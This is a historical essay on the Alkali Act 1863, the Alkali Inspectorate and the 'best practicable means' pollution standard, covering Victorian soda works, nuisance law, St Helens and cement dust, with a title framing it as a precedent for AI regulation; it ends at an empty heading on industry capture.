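# The Alkali Act 1863 and "best practicable means" as a precedent for AI regulation

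## The soda industry's acid gas and the Act of 1863

The Alkali Act 1863 was a British statute that set a fixed standard for soda works, requiring each to condense at least 95 per cent of its acid gas rather than release it into the air. It also created a national body of inspectors, the Alkali Inspectorate, to enforce the rule. The Act comes up in arguments about AI because it is an early case of a government regulating a changing technology that its makers understood better than officials did. Admirers think the Inspectorate kept pace with industry, though critics think it grew too close to the firms it regulated. The flexible duty at the centre of those arguments, to use the "best practicable means" of preventing pollution, came only in 1874.

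### The gas and the tower

Soap, glass and paper makers all needed soda, an alkali, and British manufacturers made it from salt by the Leblanc process, which takes its name from the French chemist Nicolas Leblanc. In the first stage workmen heated common salt with sulphuric acid:

2NaCl + H₂SO₄ → Na₂SO₄ + 2HCl

Later stages used coal and limestone to turn the sodium sulphate into soda. The other product was hydrogen chloride, which the Victorians called muriatic acid gas. Works with no use for the gas sent it up the chimney, and it formed hydrochloric acid in the damp air.

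By the 1850s British works were decomposing some 250,000 tons of salt a year and releasing about 115,000 tons of acid gas, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate*. That much pure salt, fully decomposed, would give about 156,000 tons of hydrogen chloride, since 58.4 parts of salt by weight yield 36.5 parts of gas. The Group does not explain its lower figure. If it counts only gas that reached the air, the difference of 41,000 tons, roughly a quarter, could be gas that some works were already catching, plus an allowance for impure or unreacted salt, but this is a guess. The 115,000 tons is more reliable as an order of magnitude than as an exact measurement.

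In the House of Commons debate recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 19 June 1863 vol 171 cc1162-75*, Henry Bruce explained the bill for the government and went through the evidence of damage. Around St Helens in Lancashire, the gas injured and sometimes killed trees and made houses uninhabitable. Cows gave poorer milk and miscarried. The MP Edward Bouverie thought science had been reducing the nuisance, but Lord Stanley answered that it grew worse every year and that farmers were retreating ever further from the works.

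A remedy had existed since 1836, when William Gossage, an alkali manufacturer in Worcestershire, patented a tower for dissolving hydrogen chloride in water. The gas dissolves very readily (a litre of cold water takes up around 500 litres of it), but a works had to bring a large, moving stream of it into contact with enough water. Loose packing such as coke filled Gossage's tower. Water trickled down through the packing and spread into a thin film over a very large surface, and the gas dissolved in the film as it passed through the same gaps. Acid ran out at the bottom. The trade called this process condensation.

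James Muspratt, whom *Some Founders of the Chemical Industry* (Allen, 1907) calls "the father of the alkali trade", did not believe in condensing the gas. The legal scholar Pontin reports in *Nuisance Law, Regulation, and the Invention of Prototypical Pollution Abatement Technology* that by 1860 many works, and perhaps most, were nevertheless condensing it, although no statute required them to. Pontin credits the courts, because a works that neighbours had sued had to choose between cleaning up and closing down.

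The threat of a lawsuit did not persuade every manufacturer to install condensers. Bruce told MPs that the principal manufacturers had done so, but that others had held back because the process was rather expensive and the trade could profitably sell only a third of the acid it produced. He said the manufacturers had tried to deal with the problem among themselves and failed because some firms would not co-operate. They had proposed an association that would have employed its own inspectors, with sub-inspectors visiting members' works every day.

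Owning a tower also did not guarantee running it properly. Lord Derby, the Conservative leader and a former prime minister, told the House of Lords that careless workmen and inattentive masters still let large amounts of gas escape (Hansard, *HL Deb 16 April 1863 vol 170 cc169-78*). The gas could be invisible, he said, so neighbours could not prove what had come out of a chimney. He wanted inspectors who might arrive at any hour, day or night.

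### What the courts could and could not do

Before 1863 the main check on soda works was nuisance law, the judge-made law that lets neighbours sue over harm to their land and win damages or an injunction. A claimant had to prove that a particular works had done the damage. This was not hard in the industry's early days, because the works stood far apart and had low chimneys. Then more works opened in the same districts and built taller chimneys, which spread the gas over a wider area, where it mixed with gas from other works. By the 1860s, Bruce said, it was difficult to trace an injury to any one works. The alternative, a criminal indictment, was harder still because the prosecutor had to identify the source and also show that the harm was public.

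The law still had some force. Liverpool's corporation had indicted Muspratt in 1838 over his works in the town. Richard Cobden, the free-trade MP, recalled a large alkali works near Newton whose owners lost to one landowner after another until they blew up their own chimney with gunpowder. Cobden told the story to show that landowners were not helpless, and that Parliament therefore owed the manufacturers some consideration.

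A small case then worsened the outlook for every polluter in St Helens. In January 1863 the county court there awarded £11 to William Ratcliffe, a farmer whose crops had been ruined by fumes from the copper smelters Newton, Keates & Co. *The Control of Alkali Pollution in St. Helens, 1862-1890* (Hawes, 1995) explains that the case mattered despite the small award because the judge held that even if fifty firms had contributed to the damage, the victim could recover the full amount from any one of them. That firm would then have to seek the others' shares itself. The difficulty of tracing the gas had protected manufacturers for years, but under this ruling they would have had to deal with it instead of the farmer.

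In July 1863 William Tipping, who owned the Bold estate near the town, sued another copper works in the case now known as Tipping v St Helens Smelting. The company argued that it was following normal industry practice, that it had chosen a reasonable place for a smelter, and that Tipping had come to the nuisance by buying an estate next to it. It lost in the House of Lords. A rich firm could pay damages and continue production, but in November 1865 an injunction obliged the works to close. Pontin adds that the firm moved into the middle of the manufacturing district and fitted equipment there to clean its gases.

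Hawes treats the Ratcliffe judgment as further encouragement for the soda makers to co-operate, which is reasonable, since it came a few months before the bill reached the Lords. But it cannot have been the original cause of their accepting regulation, because the leading manufacturers had already agreed to the main terms in 1862. Tipping's action came later still, in the month the bill became law. The defendants in both cases smelted copper, which the Act did not cover. Landowners issued many writs for the summer assizes of 1865, but the judges there rejected the Ratcliffe rule, and an appeal court later confirmed that a company was liable only for damage that a claimant could trace to it. The law was therefore at its most threatening for about two and a half years, and Parliament happened to legislate during that period.

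### The bargain

Lord Derby began the parliamentary inquiry on 9 May 1862, when he moved for a select committee of the Lords on noxious vapours. His land bordered St Helens, and he and other prominent landowners there had complained of dead vegetation, falling land values and the expense of going to court. The Spectator reported on 10 May that he planned for the committee to look first at the extent of the injury, then at the existing law, and then at how to improve it. Five of the committee's fourteen members owned estates. Gossage gave evidence about his tower, and John Hutchinson, an alkali maker at Widnes, submitted a statement of co-operation on behalf of some manufacturers.

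Before the committee met, a group of manufacturers had already drafted a set of controls with Derby, including the requirement to condense 95 per cent of the gas. Hawes calls the agreements "covert". David Gamble, the most prominent alkali maker in St Helens, took part in them but still found the idea of inspection objectionable.

Lord Stanley of Alderley, the minister who introduced the bill in the Lords, said the manufacturers had pledged every assistance on condition that Parliament dealt with them by special legislation and put any similar rules for other industries into a separate bill. He accepted this, so the alkali makers avoided the general reform of nuisance law that several peers on the committee's side would have preferred. Stanley also left out the makers of sulphuric acid and ammonia alum, although the chemist Lyon Playfair had told the committee that their fumes were harmful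 too.

The bill was also lenient in fixing a result without specifying any apparatus, so a manufacturer could reach 95 per cent however he liked. Because it bound every alkali works in the country, a firm that had already paid for its towers would no longer face competitors who had not. Nobody in the debates listed this advantage among the trade's demands, but it follows from the failure of the voluntary scheme and probably explains some of the goodwill.

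In the Commons, most of the manufacturers' amendments came from Hussey Vivian, heir to a South Wales copper-smelting firm that had itself fought a famous case over fumes. He reminded members that the alkali trade employed 19,000 people and produced goods worth £2.5 million a year. Cobden warned that the trade would oppose the bill unanimously unless it included the protections manufacturers had suggested. MPs conceded several of these. An inspector who wanted a summons would have to produce a written certificate of the facts behind his accusation, and the owner would receive a copy. The MP Joseph Henley objected that this gave the defendant all the evidence against him. The House also dropped a requirement that each works register the articles it intended to make.

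Given all this, the 95 per cent figure seems less daring. It was a severe demand for works that had been losing as much as half their gas, but a well-run works with a good tower was already meeting it. When Derby teased Stanley of Alderley the following year about his earlier caution, Stanley replied that he had never worried about the alkali works, because the machinery already existed there and the manufacturers were ready to use it (Hansard, *HL Deb 24 June 1864 vol 176 cc253-5*).

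### The terms of the Act

The Act took effect on 1 January 1864. It covered works making alkali, sulphate of soda or sulphate of potash by processes that gave off hydrogen chloride, and required each to condense at least 95 per cent of that gas to the inspector's satisfaction. If every works had condensed exactly 95 per cent while using as much salt as in the 1850s, about 7,800 tons of gas a year would still have reached the air.

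Owners had to register their works or face a penalty of up to £5 for each day they failed to. Inspectors could enter at any hour to examine the condensing apparatus, and anyone who wilfully obstructed them risked a £10 penalty. The inspectors had no power to order changes to the manufacturing process. Bruce conceded that the scheme was novel. Earlier inspectors had looked after the safety of workers, and Parliament had never before set up inspection to protect property.

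The penalties went through several versions. The bill originally set a fine of £50 for a first offence and only £20, or £2 a day, for each later one. Derby thought this was the wrong way round and said many manufacturers would rather pay £2 a day than buy machinery. The Lords responded with a penalty of up to £100 for any offence after a previous conviction (Hansard, *HL Deb 27 April 1863 vol 170 c770*), and the Commons then removed a separate daily fine for continuing offences. These were small sums for a business of any size, but Stanley of Alderley said the amount was not the main point. He argued that a conviction would help neighbours who sued for damages, because it would show that the manufacturer had neglected his duty, and he predicted that numerous actions would follow a conviction as a matter of course (Hansard, *HL Deb 23 April 1863 vol 170 cc549-51*). The Act thus left nuisance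 law in place and gave claimants an official finding against a named works, which they had previously lacked.

MPs spent much of their time debating who should hear the cases. The bill sent them to quarter sessions, where local magistrates presided. John Bright objected that many of these magistrates were landowners with a personal interest in the outcome, and others replied that most magistrates in Lancashire had connections with manufacturing. The Commons voted 111 to 67 to keep the clause, but the final Act sent the cases to the county courts, where a professional judge presided.

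Bouverie, who disliked the whole policy, had asked for a time limit so that Parliament would have to reconsider it, and he got one. The Act was to expire on 1 July 1868. As that date approached, the minister Stephen Cave moved to renew it unaltered. He said that manufacturers had once doubted whether they could bring the escape below 10 per cent, and that the average was now under 1 per cent (Hansard, *HC Deb 08 June 1868 vol 192 cc1296-7*). Parliament made the Act permanent. The only complaint in that short debate came from Alderman Lusk, who thought those who benefited from the inspectors should pay for them.

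### Smith and his inspectors

The Board of Trade chose Robert Angus Smith as the first Inspector. He was a Scottish chemist who had worked with leading scientists, including Playfair and the German chemist Justus von Liebig. *Acid Rain and the Rise of the Environmental Chemist in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, the Environmental Chemistry Group's review of Peter Reed's biography of Smith, describes how life in industrial Manchester led him to study dirty air, bad water and poor housing. In 1852 he had found sulphuric acid in rain, which the Glasgow City Heritage Trust's *Acid Rain and the Boar's Head* links to his difficulty in measuring the air directly. In 1857 he had testified in a nuisance case against Peter Spence, an alum manufacturer, and the experience left him anxious to avoid prosecutions where he could.

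Smith's staff was tiny. The Board of Trade asked the Treasury for an Inspector at £1,000 a year and four sub-inspectors at £500 each. The Treasury cut the salaries and urged the Board to make do with half the staff. After much lobbying, the Board kept all four sub-inspectors, at £400 each, with £700 for Smith. Salaries totalled £2,300 a year, for overseeing an industry whose annual output was worth about a thousand times as much. According to Pontin, the Treasury at first saw inspection as simply policing rules and did not expect to pay for scientific research.

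Each sub-inspector had a district. Alfred Fletcher covered the west from Liverpool, and his colleagues worked from Manchester, Newcastle and Glasgow, with the Glasgow sub-inspector covering both Scotland and Ireland. The Act did not specify how to measure how much gas a works had condensed, so the five men had to devise a method that would stand up in court.

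## How inspectors set and tightened the standard

To check the 95 per cent rule, an inspector needed to know how much hydrogen chloride a works had made and how much had escaped. He could work out the amount made from the salt that had gone into the furnaces. To find the amount that escaped, he had to test the gas in the flues, where the acid level could change from hour to hour. This made the rule awkward to enforce, and by 1874 the government had also decided that the rule allowed too much damage.

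### The limit of 1874

Lord Walsingham, who took an amending bill through the Lords, gave the reasons in a debate on 25 June 1874 (Hansard). The few soda works of 1863 had grown to 130 or 140, most of them along the Mersey and the Tyne. With so many chimneys, he said, an escape of 1 per cent might do more harm than 5 per cent had done before. A sudden release on a single night could also ruin fruit trees in bloom.

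The bill therefore limited the acid to one-fifth of a grain per cubic foot of air, smoke or chimney gas leaving a works, or about 0.46 grams per cubic metre. Walsingham said most manufacturers had shown that they could keep within this limit, so the bill, like the 1863 Act, held every works to a standard that the better ones already met.

A works that uses 100 tons of salt makes about 62 tons of hydrogen chloride, so the 95 per cent rule lets it release about 3.1 tons. If it doubles its output, it may release 6.2 tons. The rule also doesn't limit when the gas is released. The works makes 5 per cent of a day's gas in 72 minutes, so, as Walsingham pointed out, a manufacturer could let his gas go untreated for over an hour a day and still comply if he condensed all of it the rest of the time.

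A limit on concentration closes the loophole, because untreated gas would exceed it some twenty times over. Its weakness is that a works can dilute its gas with more air. An article of about 1889, republished as HackerNoon's *Alkali manufactories*, gives the average escape in the previous year as 1.96 per cent of the acid produced, or 0.089 grain per cubic foot. Together those figures imply roughly 6 million cubic metres of chimney gas for every 100 tons of salt, which makes it possible to compare the two limits:

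| Salt used | Chimney gas | Release allowed by the 95 per cent rule | Release allowed by the one-fifth grain limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tons | 6 million m³ | 3.1 tons | 2.7 tons |
| 100 tons, with twice the air | 12 million m³ | 3.1 tons | 5.4 tons |
| 200 tons | 12 million m³ | 6.2 tons | 5.4 tons |

For an average works, the new limit was only slightly stricter than the old one, equivalent to condensing about 95.6 per cent of the acid. Its main effect would have been on sudden releases. A works that drew in twice the air could double its allowance without condensing any better, unless the percentage rule still applied. Both allowances grew with output, and neither limited the total acid that fell on a district, although that was the problem Walsingham had started from.

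The concentration limit introduced in 1874 almost certainly applied alongside the percentage rule from the beginning, although the Environmental Chemistry Group writes that it replaced the rule. The 1863 Act stayed in force until a new Act superseded it at the start of 1882, and the article of about 1889 gives both limits as current law. The *Alkali, &c. Works Regulation Act 1906*, which consolidated the earlier legislation, requires alkali works both to condense 95 per cent and to keep within one-fifth of a grain. Some of the confusion may come from other works that gave off hydrogen chloride, such as those making the acid for sale, because the 1906 Act applied only the concentration limit to them.

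The 1906 Act also dealt with some of the ways a concentration can mislead. Inspectors had to calculate the volume of gas as if it were at 60 degrees Fahrenheit and a pressure of 30 inches of mercury. Hot gas expands, so without this correction a sample at 300 degrees would appear to hold about a third less acid per cubic foot. In sulphuric acid works, inspectors measured the waste gases before any air or smoke had mixed with them, so owners could not meet the limit by diluting them. The Act did not extend that precaution to hydrogen chloride.

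### Best practicable means

Walsingham said the 1863 Act had covered only hydrogen chloride because nobody then had a good enough way to condense the other gases. By 1874 methods had improved, but not enough to justify a numerical limit for each gas. Clause 5 of the bill instead required the owner of every alkali works to use the "best practicable means" (BPM) of preventing the discharge of these other gases.

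Sources also disagree about when this duty began. The Environmental Chemistry Group traces it to discussions at a royal commission on noxious vapours, appointed in 1876, and to the Act of 1881 that followed. Pontin dates it to 1874, and Hansard supports him, recording that the Lords agreed to clauses 1 to 5, with amendments, on 2 July 1874. Another article from the Environmental Chemistry Group, *Robert Angus Smith and the pressure for wider and tighter pollution regulation*, says that the 1874 revision brought sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide under control, which also fits the earlier date.

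Pontin says the 1881 Act extended BPM to the pollution of water and land. The Environmental Chemistry Group adds that it let ministers bring new processes and gases under control by order, without waiting for a full parliamentary inquiry. Parliament remained involved, and in 1884 it passed an Act to confirm an order on salt works. By 1906 the schedule listed 21 classes of works, including those making nitric acid, chlorine, tar and zinc.

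Under section 27 of the 1906 Act, BPM covered the provision of suitable equipment, its efficient maintenance, the way workmen used it, and the owner's "proper supervision" of any operation that gave off gas. A manufacturer with an excellent tower but careless workmen could therefore be in breach. This addressed Lord Derby's 1863 complaint about works that owned condensers but ran them badly.

Section 27 does not define when a method is practicable, or how much an owner should have to spend. The Act mentions cost only in the special procedure for cement and smelting works, where an inspector had to find out whether the owner could prevent the discharge "at a reasonable expense". If so, the Local Government Board, the ministry that had taken over the Inspectorate in 1872, could make an order requiring BPM. The order took effect once Parliament confirmed it. Pontin writes that the alkali legislation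 never defined BPM. That is slightly too strong, given section 27, but it is true of "practicable", the part of the term that mattered most when an inspector and a manufacturer disagreed.

### Tightening the elastic band

In practice the inspectors decided what "best practicable means" (BPM) required, and they did so in a repeating cycle. They looked for the best method in use at any works, or helped to develop one, and then expected every comparable works to adopt it. They could also set a presumptive limit, which was their own emission figure based on what the method achieved, and presume that any works meeting it was using BPM. When somebody found a better method, the inspectors lowered the figure and the cycle began again. Pontin similarly writes that the Inspectorate saw its duty as spreading the standard technique, looking for cleaner ones, and making sure that works adopted these once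 they were proven.

Smith gave the royal commission the example of a furnace that kept breaking down, which led to poor condensation. He thought the inspector should bear the responsibility for this while manufacturers had nothing better. He expected that someone would soon build a furnace without these "weekly and almost hourly accidents", and that the responsibility would then pass largely to the manufacturer. An escape of gas that was excusable before the better furnace existed could therefore become a failure of duty once manufacturers could get one.

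He and Alfred Fletcher, who succeeded him as Chief Inspector in 1884, thought this bound manufacturers more tightly than a numerical limit could. In words that Pontin quotes from the commission's evidence, BPM was "an elastic band, and may be kept always tight" as knowledge improved. Fletcher objected that a manufacturer who had met a fixed limit had no reason to go further or to pay for research. They also argued that where no adequate method existed, a fixed limit would be either impossible to meet or too loose to matter, whereas BPM obliged the owner to do what he could in the meantime. According to the Environmental Chemistry Group, manufacturers supported this approach.

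Setting and tightening the standard required patience from the inspectors. When critics accused them of being slow to prosecute, a peer replied in March 1876 that they were allowing time for experiments and alterations, and wished "to lead rather than to drive men" (Hansard).

The history of hydrogen chloride supports Fletcher's view of fixed numbers. Under the 1906 Act, an inspector could not use the BPM duty to object to hydrogen chloride in chimney gas that was within the one-fifth grain limit. The duty therefore could not tighten that limit, even though hydrogen chloride was the gas the 1863 Act was passed to control. By about 1889 the average works was already emitting less than half the permitted concentration, but the legal limit never changed. The amended text of the 1906 Act still contains it, converted to 0.46 grams per cubic metre.

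Limits written into a statute could also be hard to adapt to particular processes. The 1906 Act limited works that concentrated sulphuric acid to one and a half grains per cubic foot, but one method, the over-heat pan process, evidently could not meet that limit yet. Parliament had to write an exception into the Act, allowing that process two grains for three years. With a presumptive limit, the Chief Inspector could have made the same concession himself.

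The claim that BPM was "more binding" than a figure needs some qualification. BPM became stricter only if inspectors kept raising their demands, and no statute required them to. Parliament also set a lower maximum fine for breaching BPM. In 1906 it was £20 for a first offence, compared with £50 for failing to condense enough hydrogen chloride.

### Who decided what was practicable

The courts formally had the final say under the 1906 Act, which made an owner liable if he had failed to use BPM "in the opinion of the court". But only the Chief Inspector, or another inspector chosen by the Local Government Board, could bring a case, and he first needed the central authority's approval. At least 21 days before the hearing, an inspector also had to give the owner written notice of the means the owner had failed to use and the means that the Chief Inspector thought would be enough.

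That notice protected owners from vague demands to do better. It also tied prosecution to methods the Inspectorate could name, so an inspector could hardly take a manufacturer to court for failing to use something nobody had invented. Pontin says no court ever ruled on the meaning of BPM, and throughout its history it meant what the Inspectorate took it to mean.

The inspectors had the most leverage when a works opened. The Act required every alkali or scheduled works to register, and a new works could not register until it had the equipment that the Chief Inspector considered necessary. The owner could appeal to the Local Government Board, but he could not start production while he argued. Building a condenser into a new works was also much cheaper than fitting one later. The certificate of registration lasted one year, but the equipment requirement applied again only if the works had been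 closed for twelve months.

A century after Smith, ministers still left the meaning of BPM to the inspectors. In October 1972 the MP Harold Walker asked what guidance the government had given them on it. Peter Walker, the Environment Secretary, answered "None", according to Hansard (1972). The Chief Inspector instructed his staff in the light of section 27 and legal advice. Peter Walker declined to publish the instructions, because they were only guidance and readers might think them binding. Residents therefore could not look up what was expected of a nearby works.

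### How inspectors found out what was happening

All of this depended on the inspectors knowing a lot about each works. By 1906 they could arrive without notice, measure the gas and carry out experiments, but a works could still release gas between visits. Complaints from neighbours did not solve this. In 1874 Lord Ravensworth proposed that a complaint should normally trigger a special inspection. Hansard records Walsingham's reply that the managers would have plenty of warning and would behave well on the day. Ravensworth withdrew the proposal.

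Fletcher's answer was the self-acting aspirator, which drew samples of gas from the flue over several days without anyone attending to it. The inspectors left it in place permanently, under seal so that nobody at the works could interfere. The Environmental Chemistry Group stresses the importance Smith gave to this kind of chemical analysis. Records over several days also matter for interpreting the averages that the Inspectorate published. In 1868 Parliament heard that less than 1 per cent of the acid was escaping. Two decades later the figure was nearly 2 per cent, which the article of about 1889 called an improvement on recent years. Condensation may have got worse as output grew, or the early inspections may have missed some of the gas.

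The inspectors also learned about the works by helping to run them. In the 1860s few works had a qualified chemist, and most owners followed a process as if it were a recipe, so inspectors ended up advising on how to operate the plant. The Environmental Chemistry Group calls them "peripatetic consultants", and Smith compared an inspector to a physician. In 1876 he reported that the industry had changed completely. By then many works had their own laboratories and chemists, who often compared their results with the inspector's. If there was a good explanation for a bad reading, a manufacturer's chemist could now give it, but the manufacturer could no longer claim ignorance.

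This arrangement carried a commercial risk, because an inspector who saw a clever modification at one works might soon be advising its competitor. The 1906 Act barred anyone with an interest in a chemical works, or in a patent for controlling its gases, from serving as an inspector. Owners had to provide plans of the relevant parts of their works on request, and the Inspectorate had to keep the plans secret. Smith's annual reports to Parliament contained a lot of technical detail but listed each works by registration number instead of name. Neighbours without the register could therefore learn how the industry as a whole was doing, but not which works was the worst.

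Manufacturers had another reason to keep the inspectors satisfied. The 1906 Act let a neighbour injured by a nuisance from several works claim a proportionate share of the damages from each. A works was exempt from such a claim if the Chief Inspector certified that it had been complying with the Act at the time. The certificate was useful in districts crowded with works, although it did not protect against an ordinary nuisance action.

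### Would anyone invent a better method?

A standard built on the best existing method may discourage people from improving it. Suppose a manufacturer spends heavily on research into a cleaner process, and it works. The inspector decides that the process is practicable and expects everyone to install it, including the inventor at his other works. The inventor's research has then made his own equipment obsolete. The legal scholar Anthony Ogus argued in 1982 that standards of this type leave a manufacturer with no incentive to reduce the harm from his processes or to look for better ways of doing so. David Robinson later criticised traditional pollution standards as static. Pontin, who discusses both, accepts that the argument is attractive at first sight and concedes that the statutes required regulators at most to keep up with new techniques, not to encourage them.

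Pontin replies that the inspectors chose to do more than the law required. Smith treated research as part of the job, persuaded a reluctant Treasury to raise his salary, and usually got money for laboratory space and equipment to test cleaner methods. If inspectors develop some of the cleaner methods themselves, the system depends less on manufacturers' willingness to do so. Pontin also mentions that a business that expects the standard to rise may gain an advantage by preparing before its competitors do.

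The reply works better for some periods than others. Pontin calls the regulators' contribution to invention exceptional, and ranks it below that of nuisance law, which had led to Gossage's tower before there were any inspectors. He thinks the regulators' contribution depended on prosperous firms with well-disposed owners, inspectors with a first-rate scientific reputation, and superiors who trusted those inspectors. By the 1970s the inspectors had stopped doing research and only occasionally sponsored it. Industry did the research while inspectors made suggestions, and the slow cleaning of cement works suggests that a reluctant industry could delay progress.

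Hydrogen chloride is also a poor test of Ogus's objection. The article republished by HackerNoon explains that manufacturers could sell the acid they caught, and by about 1889 they wanted to lose as little as possible to protect their profits. They also had some protection from tighter demands, because inspectors could not object to emissions within the one-fifth grain limit and so could not use BPM to make them match the best condenser in the country. Ogus's argument applies more strongly to gases that were worth nothing once caught. A patent might have helped an inventor there, because a standard that required his method would have made his competitors into customers, but he would first have had to persuade the inspectors that the method was practicable.

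### From BPM to BAT

BPM remained a central standard in British pollution law until the Environmental Protection Act 1990 replaced it with "best available techniques not entailing excessive cost", or BATNEEC, a standard of European origin. The new standard mentioned cost explicitly, whereas BPM had left it to the inspectors' judgement. Sceptical lawyers soon joked that BATNEEC really meant CATNIP, the "cheapest available technology not incurring prosecution", which Pontin connects with the old worry about incentives. Later law dropped the reference to excessive cost and kept "best available techniques", or BAT.

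The change happened one process at a time. Under the amended 1906 Act, the condensation and BPM duties stopped applying to a process covered by the new system once the authority had granted or refused it an authorisation. The Act's repeal then took effect in stages, starting in December 1994 and ending for England and Wales in December 1996.

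## What the regime achieved and whether industry captured it

British soda works released far less hydrogen chloride after 1863, although they used much more salt. According to the 1889 article republished by HackerNoon, they used nearly 600,000 tons of salt in 1888 and released about 7,600 tons of the gas. Since the 1850s the trade had more than doubled, and its emissions had fallen by 93 per cent, from roughly 115,000 tons a year. If every works had only just met the 95 per cent rule, about 19,000 tons would have escaped.

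Much of the improvement seems to have come early, judging by the low losses reported to Parliament in 1868. The best-known histories are accordingly favourable. According to Hawes, two of them, Roy MacLeod's 1965 article on the administration of the Acts and Eric Ashby and Mary Anderson's *The Politics of Clean Air* (1981), credit Smith's conciliatory manner and a cheap, simple condenser.

Inspection does not explain the whole fall in emissions. By 1888 the Leblanc makers were selling their soda at a loss and relied for their profit on chlorine products made from the acid. The gas they still lost would have been worth nearly £150,000 as bleaching powder, so they had good reason to catch it even without inspectors. That motive was weaker in 1863, when most of the acid had no profitable use.

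Historians also disagree about how much manufacturers would have done under pressure from the courts alone. Pontin thinks nuisance law achieved a lot, but quotes a contrary view from Noga Morag-Levine, whose 2011 article on the Alkali Acts and the precautionary principle finds "a widespread failure" by Victorian industry to control its pollution. If she is right, the Acts deserve more of the credit. The figures for the 1850s support her view, because nearly three-quarters of the gas was apparently still escaping some twenty years after Gossage patented his tower. Pontin's evidence that many works were condensing by 1860 shows that they had installed equipment, but it is less informative about how well they ran it.

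### Where the acid went in St Helens

The national averages covered only what left the chimneys. Hawes studied St Helens from 1862 to 1890, using local newspapers and council papers alongside the inspectors' reports, and found a much poorer record.

The Inspectorate started firmly there. Its first two prosecutions for inadequate condensation were both against St Helens firms, and Hawes suggests that Smith may have wanted to demonstrate his authority. But condensing the gas left the works with large amounts of hydrochloric acid. They made some of it into bleaching powder and poured much of the rest into the Sankey Brook and its tributaries. Along the banks lay huge heaps of alkali waste, a residue of the Leblanc process that contained calcium sulphide. Liquid draining from the heaps met the acid and gave off hydrogen sulphide, which smells of rotten eggs:

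CaS + 2HCl → CaCl₂ + H₂S

People could smell the waste up to eight miles away. The 1863 Act had solved the acid gas problem but made the waste problem worse. The Environmental Chemistry Group's *Galligu*, named after the Widnes word for the waste, describes it as even harder to manage than the acid gas.

The St Helens manufacturers were well placed to resist demands for a clean-up. One of them was mayor in each of the borough's first five years, from 1868, and the industry supported about a sixth of the population. Robert McNicoll, the town's first Medical Officer of Health, reported in 1873 that people living near the gas, especially infants, seemed to fall ill more often, although he doubted that more of them died. The council asked the firms to stop dumping acid but let them wait until they had found an arrangement that suited them, which Hawes calls "a licence to do nothing". One manufacturer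 claimed that chlorine gas made his men unusually healthy and blamed their congested lungs on drink. In his report for 1874, Smith used statistics from St Helens and elsewhere to rebut the idea that chemical fumes were good for people.

In 1867 the chemist Ludwig Mond finished work on a method of recovering sulphur from the solid waste heaps, and in 1871 James Mactear of Glasgow patented one for treating the drainage. In 1876 the council told the Local Government Board that it would ask manufacturers to adopt Mactear's process. The manufacturers ignored the request, but in January 1877, after the government had appointed a royal commission, they agreed to stop draining acid into the brook. David Gamble explained that they were making more bleaching powder and so had less acid to get rid of.

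The manufacturers kept that promise only while it cost them little. The price of bleaching powder fell, and the Leblanc makers were losing business to the Solvay process, which made soda using ammonia and gave off no hydrogen chloride. Three of the town's oldest firms went bankrupt in the winter of 1878–79. By 1880 the borough's tests showed that acid discharge had gradually returned to its former level.

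The 1881 Act required works to keep acid and alkali waste apart, and in October 1882 Smith wrote to the Leblanc manufacturers that they urgently needed to start extracting sulphur. Unhappy with their response, he concluded that they "must either be legally compelled to act, or allowed more time", and said he did not want the responsibility of further delay. He died in 1884 without having compelled them to act, and Fletcher allowed them more time. In 1890 only two St Helens firms were using the latest recovery process, developed by Alexander Chance, and both had trouble working the furnaces. Fletcher then proposed making treatment compulsory. The United Alkali Company, which absorbed all the town's heavy chemical firms that year, promised to treat all new waste within six months, but the old heaps stayed as they were until the twentieth century.

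The council had more success with the gas from the chimneys. In 1881 it asked for a resident inspector, and its councillors complained that works were releasing gas at night, when Fletcher was at home in Liverpool. The Local Government Board eventually stationed an inspector, Ballard, in the town. He worked closely with the borough's own nuisance inspectors, and by 1885 McNicoll said that the only acid escapes anyone had noted were accidental. Smith had opposed the posting because he thought the council wanted Ballard to lie in wait for offenders rather than do his proper job of spreading good working methods. At the end of 1887 the Inspectorate moved Ballard to Chester, despite the council's protests.

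Hawes has no doubt that chemical pollution in St Helens was much lower by 1890 than in the 1860s, but he attributes an important part of the fall to the decline of the Leblanc process. By the mid-1890s a third of the town's Leblanc works had closed.

### Cement and the electrical precipitator

Cement was a difficult industry for the inspectors because they had no good method to recommend. The 1881 Act therefore let them inspect cement works but did not require the works to use the best practicable means. Pontin explains that Smith asked for the power in this form so that inspectors could help develop a method.

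Smith was surprised at how backward the industry was. He described its chimneys as short cones that poured out smoke in heavy streams along the ground. Manufacturers were also using salt water and salty clay, which made the kilns give off hydrogen chloride. Smith devised a process that used fresh water instead. Pontin thinks this kind of improvement was easy to secure because the cleaner materials then cost about the same.

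Controlling dust required expensive equipment. In 1886 the physicist Oliver Lodge tested electrostatic precipitation at a lead works in Chester. A precipitator uses a high voltage to charge dust particles in the flue, so that they move to a collecting surface for removal. Fletcher was interested but did not make it a priority. The Inspectorate did not accept precipitation as BPM for cement until 1935. Pontin blames successive chief inspectors for being slow to see that it was practicable, and the industry for resisting it once they did.

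Neighbours could not rely on the courts instead. A witness told the royal commission of 1878 that cement workers mobbed people who threatened legal proceedings and threw stones at their carriages. In at least one case, a cement firm settled by buying the polluted land.

The largest concentration of cement works was on the Thames, where works within eight square miles produced about four million tons a year. Parliament debated the dust there in April 1948 (Cement Kilns, *Dust Emissions on the Thames*), and it was still a problem in the 1960s. Sydney Irving, the MP for Dartford, told the Commons in November 1962 that there had been at least five heavy falls in twelve months (Hansard 1962). In parts of his constituency, dust was falling at 100 tons per square mile per month, or about 39 grams per square metre. The minister, Keith Joseph, told Irving that about 13,500 printed postcards had arrived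 since the start of October, along with thirty individual letters and telephone calls (Hansard 1962). Pontin mistakenly describes the postcards as a residents' petition with 13,500 signatures.

Frederick Corfield, the junior minister who replied to Irving, accepted that the complaints were justified. The works had precipitators except on one kiln, which had none because the company had expected to close it. But the usual clay pits were running out, and the works had begun using clay that sea floods had soaked in the early 1950s. The clay's high alkali content produced a light, fluffy dust that blocked the precipitators. Corfield thought nobody could be blamed for failing to foresee this. Smith had warned against salty clay in 1883, but he was concerned about acid gas and could not have known about the effect on precipitators. Better clay from Essex was about a year away.

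Irving wanted an assurance that works would always match their output to what their precipitators could handle, which would have meant slowing the kilns when the equipment failed. Corfield promised everything "reasonably possible" but did not give that assurance. He said the industry's contribution to the economy was essential and that nobody would suggest reducing it.

Conditions improved nationally. Between 1958 and 1970, annual emissions of cement dust fell from over 100,000 tons to about 36,000 even though industry expanded, and a minister attributed the fall to voluntary co-operation (Hansard (1971)).

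### The charge that industry was in control

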